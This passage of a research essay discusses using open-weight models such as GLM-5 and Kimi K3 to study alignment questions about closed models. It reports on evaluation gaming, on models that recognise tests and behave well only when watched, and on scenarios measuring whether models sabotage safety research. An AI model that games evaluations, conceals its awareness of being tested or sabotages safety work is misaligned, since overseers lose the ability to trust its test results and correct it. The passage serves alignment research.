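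A large open model can also show that a behavior is possible. One convincing case of evaluation gaming in GLM-5 proves that a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can do it without being specially trained to. That case can't establish how often Claude or GPT does it. Failing to find a behavior is much weaker evidence, as the Llama result shows, because the reason could be the model's size, its training or the experimenter's settings.

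Safeguards, deception and sabotage in Kimi K3 would deserve white-box study even if there were no closed models for it to stand in for. Companies and individuals already use open models, and UK AISI notes that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

A smaller model from the same company is the better choice for studying anything the company trains into its models on purpose. For example, gpt-oss-120b is better suited to studying how OpenAI's written specification of behaviour changes a model's representation of instructions. It is also cheaper to run, so a research group can afford more controls.

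Claims about a particular closed model need to be tested on that model, and some of that testing doesn't require internal access. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes plans to scale its steering experiments up to Kimi K3 and to run prompting experiments on closed models. In preliminary results on Qwen3.6-27B, rewording prompts to make a task look more or less automatically graded shifted behaviour in the same direction as steering. Researchers could do the same with the GLM-5 vectors that change a test's apparent purpose, by writing prompts that suggest each purpose and running them on GLM-5 and Claude.

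Suitable behavioural tests already exist for both open and closed models. Anthropic has run the same set of simulated misalignment scenarios on its own models, those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, as research assistants at an AI lab and measured whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the test from real use. If a prompt changes GLM-5's behaviour but not Claude's, the open-model finding doesn't transfer. If it changes both, the two models respond to the same cue, though perhaps through different mechanisms.

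A closed model's text is not enough to go on when the model recognises a test without saying so. Apollo Research tested early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 and, according to Ivanov, said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because its evaluation awareness was so strong. Anthropic could also steer its own models. Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests, but steering against evaluation awareness raised the rate to roughly 8%. To measure how often a specific Claude model behaves well only because it is being watched, an outside group would need an arrangement with Anthropic to access that model's activations. Experiments on GLM-5 can help the group decide what to ask for and which controls to insist on.
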